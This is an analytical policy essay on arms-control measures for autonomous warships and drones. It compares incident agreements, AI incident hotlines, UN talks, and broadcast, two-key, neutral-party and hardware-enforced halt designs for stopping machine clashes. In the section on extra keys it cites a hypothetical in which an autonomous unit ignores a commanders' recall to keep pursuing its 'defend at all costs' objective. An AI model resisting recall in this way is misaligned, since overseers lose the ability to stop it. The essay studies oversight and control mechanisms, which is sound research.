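The United States proposed talks in March 1968, after a series of dangerous encounters between US and Soviet ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty there.

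Under the agreement, ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use international signals when they manoeuvre close together. Ships spying on others must keep a safe distance. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or launch objects towards them. The rules help a captain judge whether an approaching ship is hostile, but they give him no authority over it.

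According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement because the discussion was practical and drew little political attention. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that made similar agreements with Moscow.

The agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. In the 1980s, for example, Soviet warships deliberately pushed against American ones. Relations between the two countries had also improved in the early 1970s, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction the agreement caused.

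Captains had a good reason to follow these rules, because a collision could kill their own crews. A navy that sends cheap uncrewed boats risks much less by breaking the rules.

### An agreement for autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Governments would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They might also give notice of deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. The main attraction is that outsiders can observe a machine's behaviour without seeing its code. If the rules required boats to stay 500 metres apart, South could measure the distance by radar.

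Horowitz and Scharre also suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous weapons fire only if someone fires at them first. In the strait, the southern boat that mistook a swerve for an attack would have held its fire, and the clash would not have begun. But if a stray shot still hit a boat, both fleets could return fire and the exchange could grow as before.

The drawback of promising to shoot second is that a navy has to accept the enemy's first salvo. CNAS's 2024 report argues that in missile-age naval warfare, the side that first attacks effectively tends to win. Suppose South has 40 boats and North has 50. If South sinks 20 of North's boats by surprise, it has the larger fleet, by 40 to 30. By promising to shoot second, South would give up that opportunity and have to trust North to do the same.

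Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that such incentives can destroy a rule. Their example is prize law, the old rules about which ships a navy could attack or seize in wartime. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow these rules, which made them easy to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

Another of their ideas is to mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or a radio broadcast. When a fighter pilot tips a wing, the other pilot can see the missiles underneath. A painted stripe proves much less, because the owner can paint it on any boat and an enemy cannot check the software, just as Washington could not check where Russian missiles were aimed. An accurate marking could also be risky for the owner. CNAS notes that a rival might provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it is programmed, and a marking would show which craft to provoke.

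### The 2024 proposals

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, developed these ideas in CNAS's 2024 report. He expects large numbers of autonomous weapons at sea and in the air regardless of diplomacy, so he prefers confidence-building measures to a ban. Such measures are agreed practices, such as notifications or rules of conduct, that lower the risk of accidental war.

Existing rules fit uncrewed craft badly. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it, and the drone crashed. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, writes that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew. A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China also appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It tells commanders not to point lasers at people, but does not mention blinding a robot's cameras or jamming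 its control link. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* adds that some rules call for lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel cannot have on board. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, suggests that this poor fit with maritime law could contribute to unpredictable escalation.

Updated rules might not have saved the drone, because the Russian pilots were harassing it on purpose. Shugart's measures are meant for governments that want to avoid a clash. He would extend the existing agreements to uncrewed craft, give those craft standard signals and radio frequencies, discourage each side from blinding or jamming the other's craft, and ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

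One proposal is a signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and no longer obeys its owner. Crewed ships already show two red lights, one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre. If a northern boat with a broken rudder sent the "gone rogue" signal, South would know that nobody had ordered it to charge. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, the opponent never learned that a harsh move had been an accident.

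The signal would not have helped in the original clash, because neither boat had malfunctioned. A government could also send the signal falsely, either to bring a boat close to the enemy or to excuse an attack afterwards. South's safest response to a boat signalling that it is out of control may be to sink it, and North would have to decide in advance whether to tolerate that.

Shugart also proposes areas where uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed. He doubts that Washington and Beijing would agree on permanent zones, but thinks one or both could announce temporary ones in a crisis. A similar restriction may have saved lives on the border between India and China. The two countries had agreed to limit weapons there, and when their troops clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. Some troops still died, and CNAS cites some Indians who believe both sides now regularly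 violate the agreements.

### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS tested its ideas in a tabletop exercise run by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution. The participants included American officials and officers, academics and experts from AI companies. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written by a participant whose organization had given the project $100,000, describes the scenario. It is set in 2030, when China is holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. China and the United States have both deployed large numbers of autonomous craft. The organizers divided the participants into groups and asked them to imagine how the crisis would develop depending on which measures were already in place.

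Shugart concluded from the exercise that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed craft can serve as what he calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A government can show resolve by shooting down a drone without killing anyone, and Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that the other side is less likely to retaliate. Leaders may drop the rules to keep this option. They would have the same reason to refuse a mutual halt, which would remove it more completely.

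The participants still thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China did not. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. This is a sensible reason to adopt the rules first, but it also suggests that they restrain the United States very little. The exercise is weak evidence about China, since the organizers were testing their own proposals and the participants were predicting how Chinese commanders would behave.

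### What the other side can check

Shugart's report recommends basing agreements on what a rival can observe. A rival can often see a craft's position, movement, lights and markings, and sometimes its weapons. If a boat broadcasts its position, the rival can check the broadcast against radar.

It is much harder to tell whether a person is steering the craft or how it will respond to an attack. CNAS also doubts that a rival could count the craft in an area, because many are small and hard to detect. North could therefore spot an armed boat inside an unarmed zone but could not be sure there were no others. A cap on boats near the strait would be hard to verify for the same reason once the boats left harbour.

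A halt signal is broadcast, so both navies could record when someone sent it, but whether the southern boats would obey it depends on their programming, which is hidden. CNAS advises against agreements that depend on hidden programming, because distrustful governments will suspect violations even when there are none.

Rules of conduct are also cheaper than a halt command in the terms of the inequality. They lower $p$, the chance of an unwanted clash, and give the enemy very little to abuse. In the first example, the halt gained South 1.0 a year at a price of 0.7, which left it 0.3 better off. Suppose that rules of conduct cut the chance of a clash from 2% to 1.5% a year instead. South would then save 0.5 a year. If it later considered adding the halt, the gain would be only

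$$0.015 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.75$$

against the same price of 0.7, so it would have little reason to bother.

But the rules may not apply when South needs them most. Shugart's proposals would let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from every rule except the ban on nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as it liked. If half of the danger came from crises in which one side had suspended the rules, the rules would save South only 0.25 a year. Governments could suspend a halt command in the same way, as Frankel's disable code shows, and would probably insist on being able to.

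### Why Beijing and Washington hold back

China's distrust of inspections is another obstacle. CNAS relies on Tong Zhao's research on China's approach to arms control verification. According to Zhao, China tends to believe that verification favours the stronger side and threatens China's own security. Some Chinese experts think the United States misused arms control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq gives this fear some support, since American intelligence exploited inspections there.

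China also tends to want trust before it accepts verification, while Western governments tend to hope that confidence-building measures will create trust. If each side insists on its own order, the process can't begin. China prefers multilateral verification to a purely bilateral arrangement, so it might find a neutral monitor easier to accept than American inspectors.

Beijing may also see some benefit in dangerous encounters. Shugart argues that Chinese officials deliberately make encounters seem riskier to discourage American operations near China, and that they treat military hotlines as a reward for better American behaviour. If he is right, a measure that makes encounters safer would reduce China's leverage.

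Some evidence points the other way. Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding an unintended war. In 2014 China joined other Pacific navies in a code for unplanned encounters at sea, after opposing earlier versions because their wording suggested the code was legally binding. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

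The United States also wants to keep its freedom of action. Shugart proposes that any American declaration say explicitly that the United States may suspend the measures. He also expects both countries to jam each other's communications in a war, so uncrewed weapons would need some autonomy to be useful, and he thinks self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy would probably not last. An expert interviewed for the report said that even the ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft might conflict with American policy, because the Pentagon does not discuss whether a particular ship carries them.

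### Warnings about AI incidents

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz regards this as evidence that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The commitment was probably easy to make. Horowitz and Scharre had predicted in 2021 that most states would sign such a pledge only if it already matched their own procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The commitment also concerns who may start a nuclear attack and does not address how to stop a fight between machines.

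After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence". The dialogue's next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

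The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had in mind incidents on computer networks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that current US-China relations allow.

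On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a gala in New York that the US-China AI incident channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the two sides also expected to share methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI.

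The 1971 Accidents Agreement also required the owner of a stray nuclear weapon to try to make it harmless, whereas the new channel, as announced, only provides for communication. A warning might stop a government from treating an accident as an attack, but the boats in the strait would start sinking each other before anyone received it.

### The UN talks

A wider group of countries has spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same treaty that requires timers on some landmines. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

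At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several meetings that week. The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

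A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and that 163 states had called for such a mandate in a UN committee the month before.

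Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). The debate has centred on which weapons to ban and how much control people must keep over the rest. Both questions concern how an army uses its own weapons.

As announced or reported, none of the nuclear statement, the AI incident channel and the new UN mandate provides for a mutual halt. Shugart's proposals don't include one either. The nearest official language is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative that sixty countries have endorsed. Its recommended safeguards for military AI include the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is an ordinary halt command that only the owner can send.

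## Broadcast, two-key and third-party designs compared

Only the owner could stop the weapon in most of the cases so far, including the American declaration. The table lists who could trigger each halt, whether the enemy could, and what happened when somebody had a reason to break it.

| Case | Who could trigger the halt | Could the enemy? | Could the other side check it? | Did it hold under pressure? |
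|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruct devices for nuclear missiles | The owner | Only with a stolen code | Yes, if the warhead exploded | The United States fielded none |
| F-35 supplies | The supplier, over months | No | The buyer would see deliveries stop | Untested |
| Starlink cuts in Ukraine | SpaceX, perhaps on White House orders | Not directly, but Ukraine asked SpaceX to cut off Russia | Users noticed at once, but not who was responsible | The cuts worked, and both armies sought substitutes |
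| Mines that become harmless | A timer, battery or spring | Only by cutting mines loose one at a time | Hardly, without taking a mine apart | The rules outlasted two world wars, but some mines failed |
| ABM Treaty | Nobody, since it limited defences | No | Yes, by satellite | For 30 years, despite one illegal radar |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | The owner | No | Partly | Mostly, though Russia's record is unclear |
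| Detargeting of 1994 | The owner | No | No | Untested, and reversible within minutes |
| Surrender | The person surrendering | Yes, by leaving the fight | Usually, by sight | Often among people, but barely tested with machines |
| UN locks in Croatia | The UN | No | Yes, by visiting | Owners broke in in the south, but not in the west |
| UN veto in Bosnia | The UN | Only by threatening peacekeepers | Yes | The UN gave way to threats |
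| Arms stores in Northern Ireland and Nepal | The owner | No | Yes, by inspection or camera | No attack tested them |
| Energy truces in Ukraine | Each government, for its own weapons | No | Partly, by counting strikes | For about a month at most |
| Rules for ships and aircraft | The owner | No | Partly, by radar | The 1972 rules reduced collisions, and the newer ones are untried |

Only a surrendering soldier could expect an enemy to stop its weapon quickly, and he had to leave the fight. States let an enemy order their medical ships to stop, but those ships are unarmed. No owner in these cases agreed to let an enemy stop weapons the owner still needed.

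Most of the halts that lasted took away weapons the owner could spare, such as a mine that had drifted off. The exception is western Croatia, where the lock held only because the attack came too fast for the Serbs to get their tanks out.

A secret arrangement between two governments would be missing from the record, since neither would have a reason to announce it. The cases also differ too much to yield a success rate. They are more useful for showing where each of the three designs would fail.

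### What an extra key adds

A wanted halt is one that both governments would have welcomed when the shooting began. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder has a 0.9 probability of sending a wanted halt in time and a 0.05 probability of causing a harmful one, independently of the others.

If either side can send the halt alone, a wanted halt fails only when both sides fail to send it. It therefore goes out with probability $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$, while the chance of a harmful halt is $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. If both sides must send it, the figures are $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. A neutral acting alone gives 0.90 and 0.05. If any two of three keyholders are enough, the chance of a wanted halt is

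$$3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 0.972$$

and the same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.9 gives about 0.007 for a harmful one.

On these figures, two of three looks like the best choice, because it is almost as likely as the broadcast to deliver a wanted halt and about 13 times less likely to cause a harmful one. But these figures rest on the assumption that an enemy sends a harmful halt only occasionally and by mistake. In a war that North has planned, North would send the halt on purpose, with a probability near 1. North might also bribe, hack or threaten the neutral. And if North were winning an accidental clash, it might withhold its key.

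The next table recalculates the results from South's point of view. The middle columns assume that North always abuses its key in a war. The second of them also assumes that North may have gained control of the neutral, which raises the neutral's total chance of causing a harmful halt from 5% to 40%. The last column assumes that North has pulled ahead in an accidental clash and so sends its key only 30% of the time.

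| Design | Harmful halt, if North abuses its key | Harmful halt, if North may also control the neutral | Wanted halt, if North is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side alone | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Both sides | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Neutral alone | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Any two of three | 0.0975 | 0.43 | 0.864 |

The two-of-three design is now more dangerous than a neutral acting alone, because North already has one key and needs only one more, which it could get from the neutral or through a mistake by South. The two-key design is still safe, but it will probably fail to produce a halt when North is winning.

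The two-key design may still be worth building, because South could accept a halt that usually fails as long as North can't use it alone. In the first example of the inequality, South gains 1.98 a year from the broadcast but loses 2.1 if North is certain to abuse it, so South refuses. With the two-key design, South loses only 0.2 and gains 0.54 even if $e$, the chance that the halt goes out, is 0.27.

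Some failures would also affect every keyholder at once. Jamming could block all the keys, or a confusing radar picture could mislead both governments and the neutral. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit because tensions have eased, but the system treats the recall as contradicting its objective to "defend at all costs" and carries on. A halt circuit outside the targeting software might avoid this problem. But if boats failed to respond to one valid halt in ten, adding keys could not raise the chance of stopping them above 90%.

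### If either side can send the halt

The unilateral broadcast is the fastest design because it needs only one message. In the earlier example, an officer who sent the halt after 30 seconds would stop the fire at about eleven times its starting level. After two minutes, the calculated increase would be about 17,000-fold, but the fleets would run out of boats or ammunition before reaching that level.

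The signal also stops the sender's own boats, so North gains from a false halt only if some of its forces keep firing, such as crewed destroyers or boats whose receivers it has secretly disconnected. A broadcast therefore works best between two navies that depend on their robot boats to a similar degree and keep their crewed warships away from the strait.

In the worst case under the broadcast design, North disconnects the receivers on twenty of its own boats, sends a genuine halt command, and sinks the southern fleet while it sits idle. Strategic Air Command refused a device whose code the Soviet Union might steal, but under the broadcast design South would give North the code.

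### If both sides must send it

With two keys, North can't halt the southern boats without South's consent. Neither government has to stop first, which should prevent the worst outcome in Aumann's game, where one navy halts and the other goes on fighting.

The protection is incomplete because the two signatures might reach the northern boats while jamming keeps them from the southern ones. The boats could wait for confirmation that the other fleet had received the halt, but that confirmation might get lost too, and so might a confirmation of the confirmation. South could exploit this by signing the halt, blocking its own boats' receivers and blaming the lost signal on the weather. Its boats would then keep firing at a northern fleet that had stopped in good faith.

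More often, the side that is ahead would probably just delay its signature. Suppose both fleets start with 50 boats, and after a minute North has 40 left and South 25. North did not want this fight, but it may now see a chance to destroy its neighbour's fleet by waiting a few minutes to sign. It could say it was still trying to reach the defence minister, and South could hardly disprove this. In Bosnia, too, the dual key let the more reluctant keyholder decide, although there the reluctance came from fear.

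Each government could avoid the delay by signing in advance and having software release its signature when the shooting passes a set level. But North could then trigger South's software with a few decoys and release its own signature at the same moment, which brings back the danger of the broadcast design.

The two-key design works best for ending a clash that both governments have noticed and agreed by telephone to stop. It would make both fleets stop at nearly the same time and leave a signed record of when. This is a modest benefit, since Russia and Ukraine managed to pause some of their strikes without such a device. The benefit would be greater for boats within sight of each other, where one side could lose its fleet if the two recalls came two minutes apart.

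### If a neutral holds a key

A neutral third party is less likely than a winning side to withhold the halt, since it gains nothing from the battle. But it would need its own sensors to watch the strait day and night, because if it relied on North's radar, North could decide what it saw. It would also have to judge within seconds whether it was seeing an accident or an invasion. If it halted an invasion midway, the invader might be left holding half an island.

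The design would need links that neither side could easily cut. Frankel suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might jointly launch the satellites that relay their destruct signals, with each satellite carrying the two countries' secret circuitry in separate packages. North and South could also share a satellite and split the cost. Each would have some reason to leave it alone in peacetime, but an attacker that wanted to prevent a halt would target it early.

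Trust is probably the hardest requirement. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider who could police agreements on AI development and conclude that a body trusted by all major powers would be extremely difficult to find or create. North and South need to agree on only one body between them, but the likely candidates all have drawbacks:

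- The UN has the most experience, but its officials in Bosnia gave way to threats, and the CIA penetrated its inspections in Iraq.
- Switzerland is buying American fighters, so an opponent of the United States might doubt its independence.
- The ICRC would probably refuse. If it halted one side's weapons in a battle, that side might stop letting it visit prisoners.
- A company can act quickly, as SpaceX did, but its owner answers to neither side.

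Individuals like Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa might be easier to agree on. They had every party's approval in Northern Ireland, but their role there did not require them to make decisions in ten seconds.

Two navies might try to protect themselves by dividing the neutral's key among three bodies and requiring two of them to agree. This helps much more when each body is already hard to corrupt. If North has an independent 10% chance of controlling each body, it has a 2.8% chance of controlling at least two. If the chance for each is 40%, the chance for at least two is 35%. The halt also now needs two slow organizations to act instead of one.

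In one of Patell and Guest's speculative proposals, the United States would place assets such as AI chips with a third party and lose them if it broke a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest worry that a country aggressive enough to break the promise might take the assets back by force, although it would then have to attack the third party and its rival at the same time. Similarly, North would need to silence the neutral's control room to prevent a halt, or seize it to send one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to give up sovereignty in the ways they discuss.

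A neutral treaty body could take the less dangerous job of holding evidence about attacks, as Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggested in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons but judged it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They proposed instead that recorders on the weapon and at the operator's console turn the data from each attack into a short, time-stamped code called a hash. Inspectors would collect the hashes while the state kept the data. If the state later changed even one bit of the data, the hash would no longer match.

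For the boats, such a recorder could log when a halt arrived and when the guns last fired. The neutral party would not need to act quickly, and a thief who stole its files would learn nothing useful from the hashes. North could then show that its boats had stopped when they received the halt. If North refused to open its records, South could ask why. This would not prevent a clash, but it would make faking or ignoring a halt riskier.

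### Hardware whose rules need several signatures

Petrie and colleagues propose using a device in place of a neutral third party, which would avoid the need to find one. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, built to a published design, that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. This processor could report what the chip has done without revealing the details, or block work that the agreed rules forbid. The proposal is mainly for data centres, and they call its use in drones more speculative.

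The rules can change only if enough of the listed parties approve. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the procedure as code. The processor computes a hash of the proposed rules and checks each signature on it against a stored list. It ignores duplicate signatures and those from unlisted parties, and accepts the new rules once $k$ of the $n$ listed parties have signed. Changing a single setting could require fewer signatures than replacing all the rules.

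This could stop South from reprogramming its boats within minutes to ignore a halt, which the other designs don't prevent. If the rule that the boats obey a halt sat in a sealed processor, and changing it required both North's and South's signatures, South could not remove it alone.

But South might then be unable to free its boats when it had good reason to. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare agreements that devices enforce with agreements that devices only verify. If one side cheats on a verified agreement, the other can abandon it at once, but if one side gets around enforced rules, the other may need much longer to unlock its own chips. A delay of a few minutes could decide a battle between two fleets in sight of each other.

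Updates also give states leverage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules expire after perhaps three months, and that chips lock down if no new version arrives, so that everyone has to install the latest one. A state could therefore disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign the new version, and it would gain most if it had secretly freed its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signatories extend the old rules. If North and South are the only signatories, a majority means both, so either could still block the extension. If one signature were enough, South could always keep its boats running, but it might also sign stricter rules in public and quietly extend the old ones for some of its fleet.

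Adding a neutral third party would let any two parties outvote the other. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto because the others might collude against them. This counts against any design in which two of three keys can stop the boats. South would probably accept such a design only if its own key were always required, and then North and the neutral party could not halt the southern boats on their own.

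Rivals who distrust each other's engineers could each build a processor to the same specification and pass everything through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock down. Aarne and Petrie point out that each processor would block a backdoor in the other. On a boat, however, a processor designed to give a wrong output would stop the boat, so each builder might gain the power to halt it that the pairing was supposed to remove.

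South could also replace the sealed processor with an unrestricted one when war came, and North could hardly check for this without learning a lot about the boat. A boat takes more knocks than a server in a guarded hall, so false tamper alarms could be a nuisance. Petrie and colleagues design binding limits on AI, but even they evidently considered a remote destruct signal too dangerous. They keep the mechanism that wipes or destroys a chip after tampering separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

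One of Aarne and Petrie's ideas comes close to an enemy-triggered halt. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to license it. Aarne and Petrie do not expect blocs to do this often, but they think the ability to do so would give states that are falling behind some leverage over the leaders. They compare it to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage-based deterrence described earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also argues that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections from their rivals.

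States might accept this for data centres before they accepted it for weapons. If a data centre is halted for a week, its owner loses a week's work and can then switch it back on, but a halted fleet may be sunk before it can be restarted.

### Limits that lower the stakes

Some of the danger in these designs comes from assuming that a halt is total and lasts until someone cancels it. North and South could agree on a much more limited halt.

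The halt could expire after a few minutes, which limits what North can gain by abusing it. If North can sink three idle boats a minute, a two-minute halt puts six southern boats at risk and a ten-minute halt puts thirty at risk. But two minutes is barely enough time for two governments to get their ministers on the phone. The boats would also have to refuse repeated halts, perhaps by accepting only one a day. Otherwise, North could send a new one each time the last expired.

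Patell and Guest describe a precedent for an expiring halt. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so the countries that feared Iranian cheating did not have to win a vote. Similarly, if a halt lapses unless both governments renew it, South does not need North's permission to fight again. But a side that was winning can also let the halt lapse and carry on.

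A halt could also cover only one zone or one class of weapon. South would risk less by agreeing to it, because the rest of its forces could still deter an attack on the halted boats and a stolen key would do less damage. But the fighting could spread outside the zone, and the two sides may disagree about where the zone lies or whether the halt covers destroyers. A narrower halt would also reassure North less. Patell and Guest argue similarly that weapons locked against offensive use reassure a rival only if they make up a large enough part of the arsenal.

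Frankel's disable code would allow the halt to be limited to peacetime. With that limit, South would not have to fear losing a long war because of the halt, but a surprise attack could still come before anyone had switched it off.

The boats could hold fire without shutting down. They could still dodge, jam incoming missiles, and report what they saw, and could resume fighting at once if the halt turned out to be a mistake. An officer might then be less afraid to send a halt in doubtful cases, so the halt would be more likely to go out in time. But North could use the pause to move its boats, which would still be armed, into a better position.

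South might also let its halted boats fire back if they were hit. North would then gain much less by abusing the halt, because its first shots would reactivate the southern fleet. But one stray shot could also restart the fighting that the halt had just interrupted.

These limits do little for the two-key design, because none of them makes a winning side send its key. They help the third-party design somewhat, since two governments might trust a neutral body with a three-minute pause even if they would not trust it with the outcome of a war. They matter most for the broadcast design, whose main fault is that the enemy can trigger it alone.

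The broadcast and two-key designs could also work in sequence. Either side could quickly trigger a three-minute pause in one part of the strait by broadcast, and the boats would resume unless both governments used their keys to sign an extension within that time. A neutral third party could hold the hashes that show who stopped and when.

Suppose that with these limits South would lose 10 from a harmful halt instead of 200. Even if North were certain to abuse the halt in a war, South's expected loss would be 0.01 × 1 × 10 + 0.1 = 0.2 a year. If such a short pause ended one accidental clash in five, South would gain 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.4 a year, so it could accept the pause without trusting North. That gain is less than the 0.5 a year that rules of conduct saved in the earlier example, and those rules need no receiver. South could adopt both, but because the rules would make a clash less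 likely, the pause would then gain only 0.3 a year, and a slightly more expensive receiver would cancel out its benefit.
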